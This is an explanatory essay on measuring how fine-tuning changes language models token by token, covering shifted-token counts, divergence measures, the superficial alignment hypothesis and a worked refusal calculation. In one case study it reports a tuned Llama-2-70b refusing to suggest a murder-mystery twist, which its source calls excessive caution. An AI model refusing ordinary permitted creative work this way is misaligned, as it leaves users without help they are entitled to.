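# Why few shifted tokens need not mean superficial change in language models

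## How a change in a language model is counted token by token

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, decline dangerous requests or work through problems. Researchers who compare a model before and after this further training find that both versions favour the same next word at most positions in a response. The two differ noticeably at only a small share of positions, and many of the words that change there are ones like "However" or "Wait". Some researchers conclude that the training changed little besides style. Others reply that a word like "However" can appear at the point where a model turns towards a refusal or a different solution. A third group accepts that the effect is large but thinks the training added no new ability.

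### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the prefix (the prompt plus everything it has written so far) to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words: "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model selects one of them, adds it to the prefix and computes a new distribution for the next position, so every later prediction depends on that choice.

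Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token, here "all", so the same prompt always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and most systems use sampling in practice. Some studies that compare models still use greedy decoding so that other researchers can reproduce their results exactly.

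### Base models and tuned models

A base model has had only the first kind of training, in predicting text. It continues documents, which is not the same as answering questions. According to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a base model that receives a user's question may repeat it, add further questions, or supply background instead of an answer. A tuned model is the same network after more training, usually by one or more of these methods:

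- Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely. In a textbook example the prompt asks how to embezzle money and the better response declines to help.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, often in mathematics, and makes the successful attempts more likely.

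### Replaying a response through the base model

The comparison requires the token probabilities of both versions of a model, as well as their text. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely release the base versions, so almost all the evidence comes from open-weight families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, whose developers have also published the base models.

Lin and colleagues set the pattern that many later studies follow. The tuned model first writes a complete response by greedy decoding. The researchers then replay that response through the base model. At the first position the base model receives only the prompt; at the second it receives the prompt and the tuned model's first token, and so on to the end. At each position the researchers look up where the tuned model's chosen token stands in the base model's list, sorted from most to least likely. That place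 is the token's base rank, written η:

$$\eta_t = 1 + \text{the number of tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than } o_t$$

Here $o_t$ is the token that the tuned model wrote at position $t$. If η is 1, both models have the same first choice and the token is unshifted. If η is 2 or 3, the token is marginal, because the base model would still be fairly likely to sample it. If η is above 3, the token is shifted. The main figure is the share of shifted tokens, which was between 5 and 7 per cent in the three pairs of models that Lin and colleagues compared at this level of detail.

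An unshifted token shows that the two models agree on the next token after a given prefix, which is much weaker than showing that they would have written the same response. The tuned model writes the prefix at every position. Where the base model would have chosen a different token, the tuned model's token is added anyway, so the divergence doesn't carry over to the next step. Lin and colleagues observe that after "Thank you for asking! The" a base model can go on to give the answer fluently, but it might never have opened that way on its own.

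The models in the original study also received only approximately the same prefix. Lin and colleagues explain in an appendix that each model was given the question in a different template. The chat version of Llama-2 used its official template, and the published example includes a long system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) that asks for safe, respectful and honest answers. The base model received only a heading and the question. Some of the measured shift could come from the system prompt rather than from training, and this seems most likely in the words of a refusal.

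Researchers choose the cut-offs. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) treats the threshold for a shifted token as adjustable and sets it to 3. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the original cut-offs to newly trained reasoning models. In one of these models, 78.9 per cent of positions are unshifted, 5.5 per cent are shifted and about 16 per cent are marginal. *Nudging* (2024) uses a stricter test of agreement, which is whether the two models rank the same token first.

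Other studies have the base model write the response instead. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) does this and records the tuned model's top-ranked token at each position. It calls a position "reranked" if that token differs from the base model's top-ranked token but is among the base model's top five, and "shifted" only if it is outside the top five. A token with a base rank of 4 is therefore shifted for Lin and colleagues but reranked here. The two studies also examine different text, since Lin and colleagues use responses written by the tuned model, while this paper uses responses from which the tuned model would have diverged.

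*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also follows the base model's path, but its main comparison is between a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 8 billion. Both use the same vocabulary, which the method requires. Because the models differ in size as well as training, their disagreement scores reflect both differences and don't measure the effect of tuning alone.

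### Rank, divergence and entropy

Base rank uses a single token from each position and ignores the rest of the distribution. It cannot distinguish a second choice that trails the first by a hair from one that trails it by 90 percentage points. Divergence measures take in the whole distribution. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing $T$ for the tuned model's distribution at a position and $B$ for the base model's, it is

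$$D_{KL}(T \parallel B) = \sum_v T(v)\,\log\frac{T(v)}{B(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Otherwise it gives the average extra surprise of someone who expects tokens to follow $B$ when they really follow $T$. The order matters, because $D_{KL}(B \parallel T)$ is generally a different number. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses the first direction and averages it over all responses that reach a given position, which produces a curve showing how far into a response the change extends. Shen and colleagues use the other direction, along with the closely related cross-entropy, which equals $D_{KL}(B \parallel T)$ plus the base model's entropy.

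KL divergence has a practical drawback. If $B$ gives zero probability to a token that $T$ might produce, the result is infinite. Exact zeros arise when researchers keep only the likeliest tokens at each position, either to save memory or to match the way the model samples. For this reason *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

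$$D_{JS}(T, B) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(T \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(B \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(T + B)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value whichever distribution comes first. With natural logarithms it never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, which limits how much a few extreme positions can raise an average.

Entropy describes one distribution at a time:

$$H(B) = -\sum_v B(v)\,\log B(v)$$

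Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when every token is equally likely. Researchers record it because it helps to predict where change will occur, although it doesn't measure the change itself. *Nudging* found that base models disagree more often with their tuned versions where the base model is uncertain. The link is loose, however, because *Sparse but Critical* found that one form of RLVR produced large divergences both where the base model had been confident and where it had been uncertain.

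### One position worked through

Lin and colleagues print the probabilities for a position in an answer about who created Superman. The tuned model has named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book", and the next token is due. Keeping only three candidates, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one and rounding gives a complete three-word vocabulary ("cre" is a fragment, presumably of "creators"):

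| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| cre | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| artists | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The tuned model, decoding greedily, writes "artists". That token is third in the base model's list, so its base rank is 3. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is

$$0.47\ln\frac{0.47}{0.66} + 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.19} + 0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.15} \approx -0.160 - 0.055 + 0.602 = 0.387$$

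The KL divergence in the other direction is 0.394, so the order happens to make little difference here. The JS divergence compares each model with the average of the two distributions, which is 0.565, 0.11 and 0.325. The KL divergence from that average is 0.0904 for the base model and 0.0899 for the tuned model, and the JS divergence is their mean, 0.090. The base model's entropy is 0.874 and the tuned model's is 0.807, both fairly high given that the maximum for three words is log 3, or 1.099.

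Whether this position counts as changed depends on the measure. Under Lin and colleagues' cut-offs it is marginal, so it is not counted as shifted. Akgül and colleagues would class it as reranked, and a test that compares the models' first choices would record a disagreement. *Sparse but Critical* sets its threshold for high divergence at 0.1, just above this position's 0.090. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. The count also depends on decoding. If the tuned model had sampled, it would have written "writers" 47 per cent of the time, and in those cases the position would have counted as unshifted, although both distributions were unchanged.

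None of these calculations takes meaning into account. Changing "writers and artists" to "artists and writers" in the Superman answer makes no difference to a reader. But if the rows were labelled "yes", "perhaps" and "no", every figure above would be the same, even though the model's preferred answer would have changed from yes to no.

### The inference in dispute

The argument from token counts to superficial change has two premises and a conclusion:

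1. Further training shifts only a small share of the tokens in a response.
2. The tokens that it shifts are mostly connectives and other words of style.
3. Therefore the change is superficial: it alters how responses are worded and leaves their outcomes alone.

Lin and colleagues assert both premises and take them as strong support for the view that tuning "primarily learns to adopt the language style of AI assistants". They add that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from the base model. Their broad class of stylistic tokens includes not only "However" and "Here" but also safety disclaimers and words such as "cannot" and "sorry", which make up most of the refusal in many responses. Lists of frequently shifted words can also mislead because a common word can rank high even if it rarely shifts. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" is among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions,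 yet the two models barely differ at the great majority of its occurrences.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that words of this kind have little effect on the text that follows. Research on forking tokens challenges this assumption. Replacing a forking token with a likely alternative substantially changes the distribution of final outcomes.

People use the word "superficial" for three different claims. In the argument above, it means that only the wording changed, while answers, refusals and factual claims stayed the same. The second claim is about position. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls safety training "shallow" when it mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, enough to start a basic refusal. A shallow change can still settle the outcome, since those few tokens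 may determine whether the user gets any help. The third claim is that training added no new ability. Akgül and colleagues argue this about RLVR, even for models whose accuracy clearly rose, because on their account it selects among continuations that the base model already ranks highly. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain that the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities before tuning, has no precise definition. Its supporters variously point out that a few training examples, a few changed parameters, or a good prompt with no training at all are enough to adapt a model. These facts show how little it takes to bring out an ability, and each is compatible with a large change in what the model ends up doing.

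## The view that few shifted tokens mean a superficial change

The idea that tuning is superficial is older than the token counts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning adds almost no knowledge or capability and mainly teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough, so they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of commercial models on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had learned from human feedback, in 65 per cent.

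Lin and colleagues point out that this support is indirect, because a small training set doesn't show where in a response the tuned model departs from the base model, or in which words. They counted shifted tokens to find out.

### What the counts found

The paper's test set had 1,000 prompts. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the base model ranked 77.7 per cent of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. The remaining 7.8 per cent, the shifted tokens, is slightly above the 5 to 7 per cent that the paper reports for its three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, though its conclusion widens that range to 5 to 8. Llama-2-Chat's training included reinforcement learning from human preferences, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. Similar words shifted in all three pairs, with "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" among the most frequent.

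The paper's main example is an answer about a dog breed. The word that answers the question, "Chihuahua", is at an unshifted position, and so are most of the details about the dog's weight and length. Given what the chat model had already written, the base model would have named the same dog.

The two models' predictions also become more similar as the response goes on. The KL divergence between them falls, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rises, approaching 1 near the end. After about the first five tokens, the average base rank is below 5. Lin and colleagues take this as further support, but by then the base model is continuing a long prefix written by the tuned model, which would make the next token easier to predict in any case.

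These observations make a better argument than the percentage alone. On Lin and colleagues' account, the base model already has the information about the dog's breed and weight but lacks the tendency to answer. Once a suitable opening is in place, it produces that information without further help. That would explain why the content words are unshifted and why the disagreement clusters near the start. The account also predicts that anything that supplies the right opening and manner should do about as well as tuning, even without training. Counting shifted tokens can't test that prediction.

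The weak point of this view is the word "stylistic", which does not fit everything Lin and colleagues say the shifted tokens do. "Thank" makes a response begin politely, "Here" often introduces a list, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", leads to a closing reminder. But on their account, the model learns other tokens, such as "However" and "sorry", to avoid producing harmful or inaccurate information. Such words affect what the user is told, and refusals are the obvious test of whether they belong in the same category as "Thank".

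### A prompt in place of training

Lin and colleagues tested the prediction with URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that they place before every new question. It contains a system prompt and three fixed questions with model answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how to question a suspect lawfully, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the third is a refusal with a suggestion to seek guidance, while the other two answers have a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly close. URIAL doesn't change the base model's parameters, so if the prompted model answers as well as the tuned one, the knowledge in its answers must come from the base model or from those 1,000 tokens.

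GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful ones for safety. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with only a bare template around the question. URIAL raised this to 4.33, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the chat model's 4.47. The two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did, with 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70b. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of responses and called most of them ties (71 per cent for Mistral and 75 per cent for Llama). In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

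This is good evidence that a prompt can produce responses that readers like as much as a tuned model's, but weaker evidence that the answers are right. GPT-4 saw only the question and the response, so it scored factuality relying on its own judgment, without a reference answer. The clarity and engagement scores reward the style that the URIAL examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues report that the open models were weak at mathematics and coding with or without URIAL, and they concede that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for interactive agents.

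Two of Lin and colleagues' case studies are also hard to reconcile with the claim that tuning doesn't change outcomes. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the tuned Mistral model said no, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, the tuned Llama-2-70b refused, while the base model with URIAL offered ten ideas. Lin and colleagues present both as harm done by tuning, through forgetting and excessive caution. They may be right, but replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, or ten ideas with a refusal, changes the outcome in a way that isn't superficial.

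Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. URIAL did much worse on this test. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 after tuning. The base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them access, scored 6.50 with the prompt, while the tuned version scored 8.99. On the first part of the questions, the prompted model beat the tuned one in only two cases, Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

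Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, where prompted GPT-4 scored 5.04 and the tuned version 9.03. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, and adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on these questions from 5.31 to 6.44, so the prompt explains part of the gap. Scores rose with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30, below those of the tuned models.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' other experiments bear directly on the hypothesis. The first supports it, and the second counts against it. In the first, the researchers used URIAL's decoding settings, greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, but gave the model no examples. A later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Base models can apparently follow instructions better than their reputation suggests, and some of URIAL's success was due to its decoding settings. In the second experiment,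 the researchers kept URIAL's three answers but attached each to the wrong question. The style was intact, yet the same model's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below its score with no examples. If the examples conveyed only style, the mismatch should have mattered far less.

### Questions with right answers

When a test has an answer key, it is clear what the grader is rewarding. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested URIAL on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also built an intermediate model meant to isolate the superficial part of tuning. They adjusted only the base model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and trained the adjustment to bring the model's predictions as close as possible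 to the chat model's. They reasoned that such a model can restyle its choice of tokens but can't learn new ways of relating one part of the text to another.

The figures below give the percentage of Llama-2's answers that were correct in mathematics, and both true and informative on TruthfulQA.

| Task | Size | Base | Base with URIAL | Base with adjusted last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
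| Mathematics | 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Mathematics | 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 23 | 50 | 55 | 71 |

The 7B model came within 0.14 points of its chat version in Lin and colleagues' grading, but it gets about a fifth as many mathematics problems right. The adjusted last layer does better and, by Chen and colleagues' calculation, recovers on average 58 per cent of the gain in mathematics and 78 per cent of the gain on TruthfulQA. They conclude that tuning is largely but not entirely superficial, but they use the word to describe which part of the network changes. An adjustment that is superficial in that sense can still nearly quadruple the number of correct answers.

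An example printed by Chen and colleagues shows how the two senses differ. The problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. The chat model begins "To find the total cost", multiplies each price by the number of dozens and reaches the correct answer, $694. The model with the adjusted last layer also begins "To find" and multiplies correctly, but it makes a mistake in the addition and answers $894. They describe "To find" as a change of answer style, but both models that begin with it then do a different calculation from the base model's.

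The paper also lists 15 positions in that answer where the base model's first choice differs from the chat model's. Most look like matters of phrasing, but at one the chat model writes the 6 in $694 where the base model would have written an 8. A tally by word type would count this as one shifted digit among many shifted function words, even though it determines whether the total is right.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found an even wider gap between what graders prefer and what is correct. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 general-purpose LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the second 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o chose between their responses to the same problems, it preferred the first copy 84.4 per cent of the time and the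 second 0.24 per cent. A grader can therefore judge a model well tuned even when most of its answers are wrong. Model graders aren't always this misleading, since GPT-4o's preferences agreed with accuracy on questions that required combining several facts.

The same researchers varied the number of training examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

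Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend the hypothesis, arguing that it never required a handful of examples to produce the best possible score. They restate it in terms of the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task, given free use of a base model. The program includes any prompt, training examples or added parameters, in compressed form. On school mathematics problems, their unadapted base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent. The shortest programs on their curves were mostly prompts, including URIAL. They also object to Chen and colleagues' test, because retraining the last layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and because they see no reason to tie superficiality to one layer.

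Half a kilobyte can't contain much mathematics, so this is strong evidence that the ability was largely there already. It also suggests that Chen and colleagues' figure for URIAL understates what prompting can do. Their base models were older and smaller, and URIAL's default examples include no mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, found that scores on competition mathematics depend heavily on the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt, and that longer examples generally help. Fine-tuning on a small training set can also have a large effect. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), a base model fine-tuned on just 20 long worked solutions outscored a much larger model that its developers had tuned for mathematics.

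Even so, a model whose score rises from under 30 per cent to 72 per cent gives different final answers to a large share of the problems, no matter how short the program that produced the change is.

### The same reading of reasoning models

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues extended the token comparison to models that write long chains of thought before answering. They replayed solutions from their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, through three models with 1.5 billion parameters: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a small reasoning model. They counted a disagreement wherever the smaller model's first choice differed from the main model's, a looser test than a base rank above 3.

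The words that most often differed included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues describe the disagreement as "primarily stylistic rather than content-based", like that between chat models and base models, though they note that these words reflect open reasoning and self-correction. "Alternatively" fits poorly under "stylistic", since in a solution it normally introduces a different method.

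Li and colleagues also found two patterns that Lin and colleagues had not seen in chat models. When they compared the large reasoning model with the base or instruction-tuned model, the disagreement rate fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose again and stayed near 0.3. Within sentences, it was about 0.4 at the first word and dropped to around 0.15 over the next few. Differences in model size can't explain much of this, because disagreement with the small reasoning model stayed low throughout. A longer prefix evidently doesn't lead a non-reasoning model to agree with a reasoning model the way it leads models to agree in chat. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is "not as superficial as instruction-following", which considerably qualifies their own description.

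They then used the sentence pattern to save computation. In their method the large model writes the opening of each sentence, at least 15 or 25 tokens, and the small model takes over once the two have agreed on five tokens in a row. The large model also writes the whole first paragraph. With the instruction-tuned model as the follower and the large model leading every sentence, the results on two sets of competition problems were as follows:

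| Who writes | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Large model leads with 15 tokens | 85.9% | 20.0% |
| Large model leads with 25 tokens | 90.8% | 40.0% |
| Large model alone | 93.6% | 66.7% |

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "wait" and "alternatively", so it doesn't show that these words produced the gains. Fifteen tokens are enough to state what a sentence will check or calculate, and on AIME the large model wrote 59 per cent of the tokens with the shorter lead and 81 per cent with the longer one. Still, the method depends on the openings of sentences influencing what follows, so the differences there are hard to dismiss as mere style.

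The number of shifted tokens also doesn't reliably indicate how much the training achieved. *The Imitation Game* compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, starting from the same base model. Both were effective, but GRPO shifted far fewer tokens. Many of the extra words that supervised fine-tuning shifted were related to formatting and description, and for those the superficial reading looks plausible. But if training can produce a comparable improvement while shifting fewer tokens, a low count alone doesn't show that the effect was small.

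### Words that carry no content

Some recent work accepts the superficial alignment hypothesis but still gives the few stylistic tokens an important role. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) observes that tuned models choose among far fewer continuations than base models do. It proposes that the base model already contains these narrow paths and that tuning steers it onto them with words like "Sure". In a test of this idea, a base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response while a smaller tuned model supplied some of the tokens. A small number of stylistic tokens was enough to bring the large model into the narrow range typical of tuned models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes tuning as "sparse capability elicitation". It argues that because few tokens add information to what the base model would already predict, training should use only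 those tokens.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This opening was the same for every problem and contained no instruction, hint or worked example. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 per cent, slightly above the 75 per cent achieved by a version trained with reinforcement learning. Longer responses don't explain the gain, because some other openings made the model write twice as much but score lower than it did with no fixed opening.

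The effect of "Okay" depends on the kind of text that followed the word in training, not on its meaning. Wang and colleagues retrained the model from an intermediate stage on text in which they had replaced "okay" with "chicken". The model then scored 37.2 per cent when its answer opened with "Chicken", against 2.4 per cent after the same retraining on unedited text. The result supports one half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the base model could evidently solve these problems before any reinforcement learning. It is a counterexample to the other half, because "Okay" is a word of style by any ordinary classification, and here it raises the score from 42 to 78 per cent.

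Zhou and colleagues had suspected something similar from the beginning. Many of the answers they wrote for LIMA acknowledge the question before answering it, and in early trials this consistent format generally improved the model's performance. They guessed that it helped the model form a chain of thought.

Lin and colleagues' evidence therefore supports a claim about where knowledge comes from, and later work on short prompts and small training sets has mostly strengthened it. The assumption that a word with no content has no effect remains unproved. Token counts can't establish it because they measure how unlikely the base model was to choose a word, not what it would have written after a different one. URIAL can't establish it either, because its examples are full of the same greetings, list openings and apologies. Its success shows that a prompt can produce those words as well as training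 can, but not how much of the response depends on them.

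## The view that a few tokens can carry a large change in behaviour

A shifted token matters to the outcome only if the response would probably have ended differently with another token in its place. The argument that a low count of shifted tokens does not imply superficial change starts from this point, and an identity from reinforcement learning makes the point precise.

### Shift times consequence

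Take one prompt and one possible outcome, such as a refusal. Let $P_B$ be the probability that the base model's response is a refusal, and $P_T$ the same probability for the tuned model. Now suppose that the tuned model writes the first few tokens and the base model finishes the response. If the tuned model writes nothing, the probability of refusal is $P_B$. If it writes all $n$ tokens, the probability is $P_T$. Moving the handover one position later changes who writes a single token, since the tuned model still writes everything before that token and the base model everything after it. The whole difference is therefore a sum of $n$ one-token differences:

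$$P_T - P_B = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim T}\left[\sum_v \big(T(v \mid s_t) - B(v \mid s_t)\big)\, V_B(s_t v)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim T}$ is an average over the prefixes that the tuned model writes. $V_B(s_t v)$ is the probability of the outcome if the base model continues after token $v$. The difference $T - B$ is the shift in a token's probability, and $V_B$ accounts for the token's effect on the outcome.

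The shifts in token probabilities at each position add up to zero, because any probability one token gains is lost by the others. If the outcome is equally likely after every candidate token, the position contributes nothing, however large the shifts. With only two candidates, the contribution is the shift in one token's probability multiplied by how much choosing that token over the other changes the probability of the outcome.

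Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the performance difference lemma. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford was one of the first to state it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that, like the one above, takes prefixes from the newer model and continuations from the older. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the reverse, in which the weaker model writes the prefixes and the stronger one completes them. Both versions give the same total. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses the same idea to assign credit to single tokens, defining a token's true advantage as the change it makes to the probability of eventual success.

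A count of shifted tokens is a crude measure of the first factor. Suppose the base model has ten candidates of nearly equal probability, and tuning raises the fifth from 9 to 12 per cent, which puts it first. That token has a base rank of 5 and counts as shifted, although it gained only 3 percentage points. If tuning instead raises a second choice from 45 to 99 per cent, the token counts only as marginal. *Sparse but Critical* reports that the number and size of the shifts moved in opposite directions when the Qwen team trained the same model with two different caps on how far one update could raise a token's probability. The tighter cap left fewer positions changed, but the divergence at the most changed positions was larger.

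A divergence measure corrects this fault but still leaves out the second factor, the token's consequence. This can't be calculated from the two next-token distributions at a position, because it depends on what the model writes afterwards. To estimate it, researchers have to fix the token, let the model finish the response many times and tally the outcomes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and found single tokens that sharply changed GPT-3.5's final answers.

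### A worked refusal

Suppose that a user asks for something dangerous and both models write replies of 200 tokens. The base model starts with a refusal opening, such as "Sorry", with probability 0.1, and the tuned model does so with probability 0.9. After that opening, either model goes on to refuse with probability 0.95. After any other opening, either refuses with probability 0.05. The two models agree at every later position. Then

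$$P_B = 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

$$P_T = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The identity gives the change in the refusal rate as the shift (0.8) times the consequence (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9), which is 0.72. Refusals rise from 14 to 86 per cent with only one token in 200, or 0.5 per cent, shifted.

Now suppose that tuning leaves the opening unchanged but teaches the model to write "let's" where the base model writes "let us", at 40 positions in the reply. Suppose too that "let's" has a base rank above 3 each time and that the rest of the reply stays the same. The consequence is zero at all 40 positions, so refusals don't change.

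| What tuning changes | Shifted tokens | Share of the reply | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening, with three or more likelier openings in the base model | 1 | 0.5% | 14% to 86% |
| The opening, with only one likelier opening in the base model | 0 | 0% | 14% to 86% |
| "let us" to "let's" | 40 | 20% | no change |

The middle row follows from Lin and colleagues' cut-off. A refusal opening with a base probability of 0.1 counts as shifted only if at least three other openings are likelier. If the base model puts the remaining 0.9 on a single alternative such as "Sure", the refusal opening ranks second, and the reply has no shifted tokens.

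The share also depends on the length of the reply. The same opening would make up 5 per cent of a 20-token refusal but 0.1 per cent of a 1,000-token one, with the same effect on the user. Average divergence also depends on length. If the other openings keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 1.76 at the opening and zero elsewhere, which averages to less than 0.01 over 200 positions.

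The share of the change attributed to each token depends on which version of the identity one uses. Suppose that the base model refuses only half the time after the refusal opening, perhaps because it writes "Sorry for the delay, here are the steps". Its overall refusal rate is then 9.5 per cent, and the tuned model's is still 86 per cent. If the tuned model writes the opening and the base model finishes, the refusal rate is 45.5 per cent, which attributes 36 points of the rise to the opening and 40.5 to later tokens. If instead the base model writes the opening and the tuned model finishes, the rate is 14 per cent, which attributes 72 points to the opening and 4.5 to later tokens. Both calculations are correct, and there is no unique way to divide the rise because the effect of the opening depends on which model writes the later tokens.

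### When a small shift does guarantee a small change

There is a sense in which a small enough change to the predictions has to be harmless. Write $d_t$ for half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities at position $t$. This is the total variation distance, and it equals the amount of probability that tuning moved from some tokens to others. Because $V_B$ always lies between 0 and 1, a position can't change the outcome's probability by more than $d_t$. Adding up the positions gives

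$$|P_T - P_B| \le \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\right] = n\,\bar{d}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average per position. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves a stronger statement, that the same kind of sum limits the total variation distance between the two models' complete responses. As Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, that distance in turn limits the change in any test someone might run on the responses. The guarantee therefore covers refusals, correct answers and factual claims alike.

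The most that any outcome's probability can change is the average shift per token multiplied by the number of tokens in the response. An average shift of 0.001 limits the change to 20 percentage points over 200 tokens, but over 1,000 tokens the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. In the refusal example, the average shift is 0.004 and the limit is 80 points, not far above the true change of 72 points.

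KL divergence gives a similar guarantee that grows more slowly with length. The divergence between whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, and a result called Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on total variation. If the average KL divergence per token is $k$, then

$$|P_T - P_B| \le \sqrt{\frac{n k}{2}}$$

When $k$ is 0.0001, the limit is 10 percentage points for a 200-token response and 45 points for a 4,096-token response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) derives a related bound on how alike two sampled responses are. That bound also grows with the square root of length, and it becomes useless once the total divergence reaches one nat (the unit used with natural logarithms).

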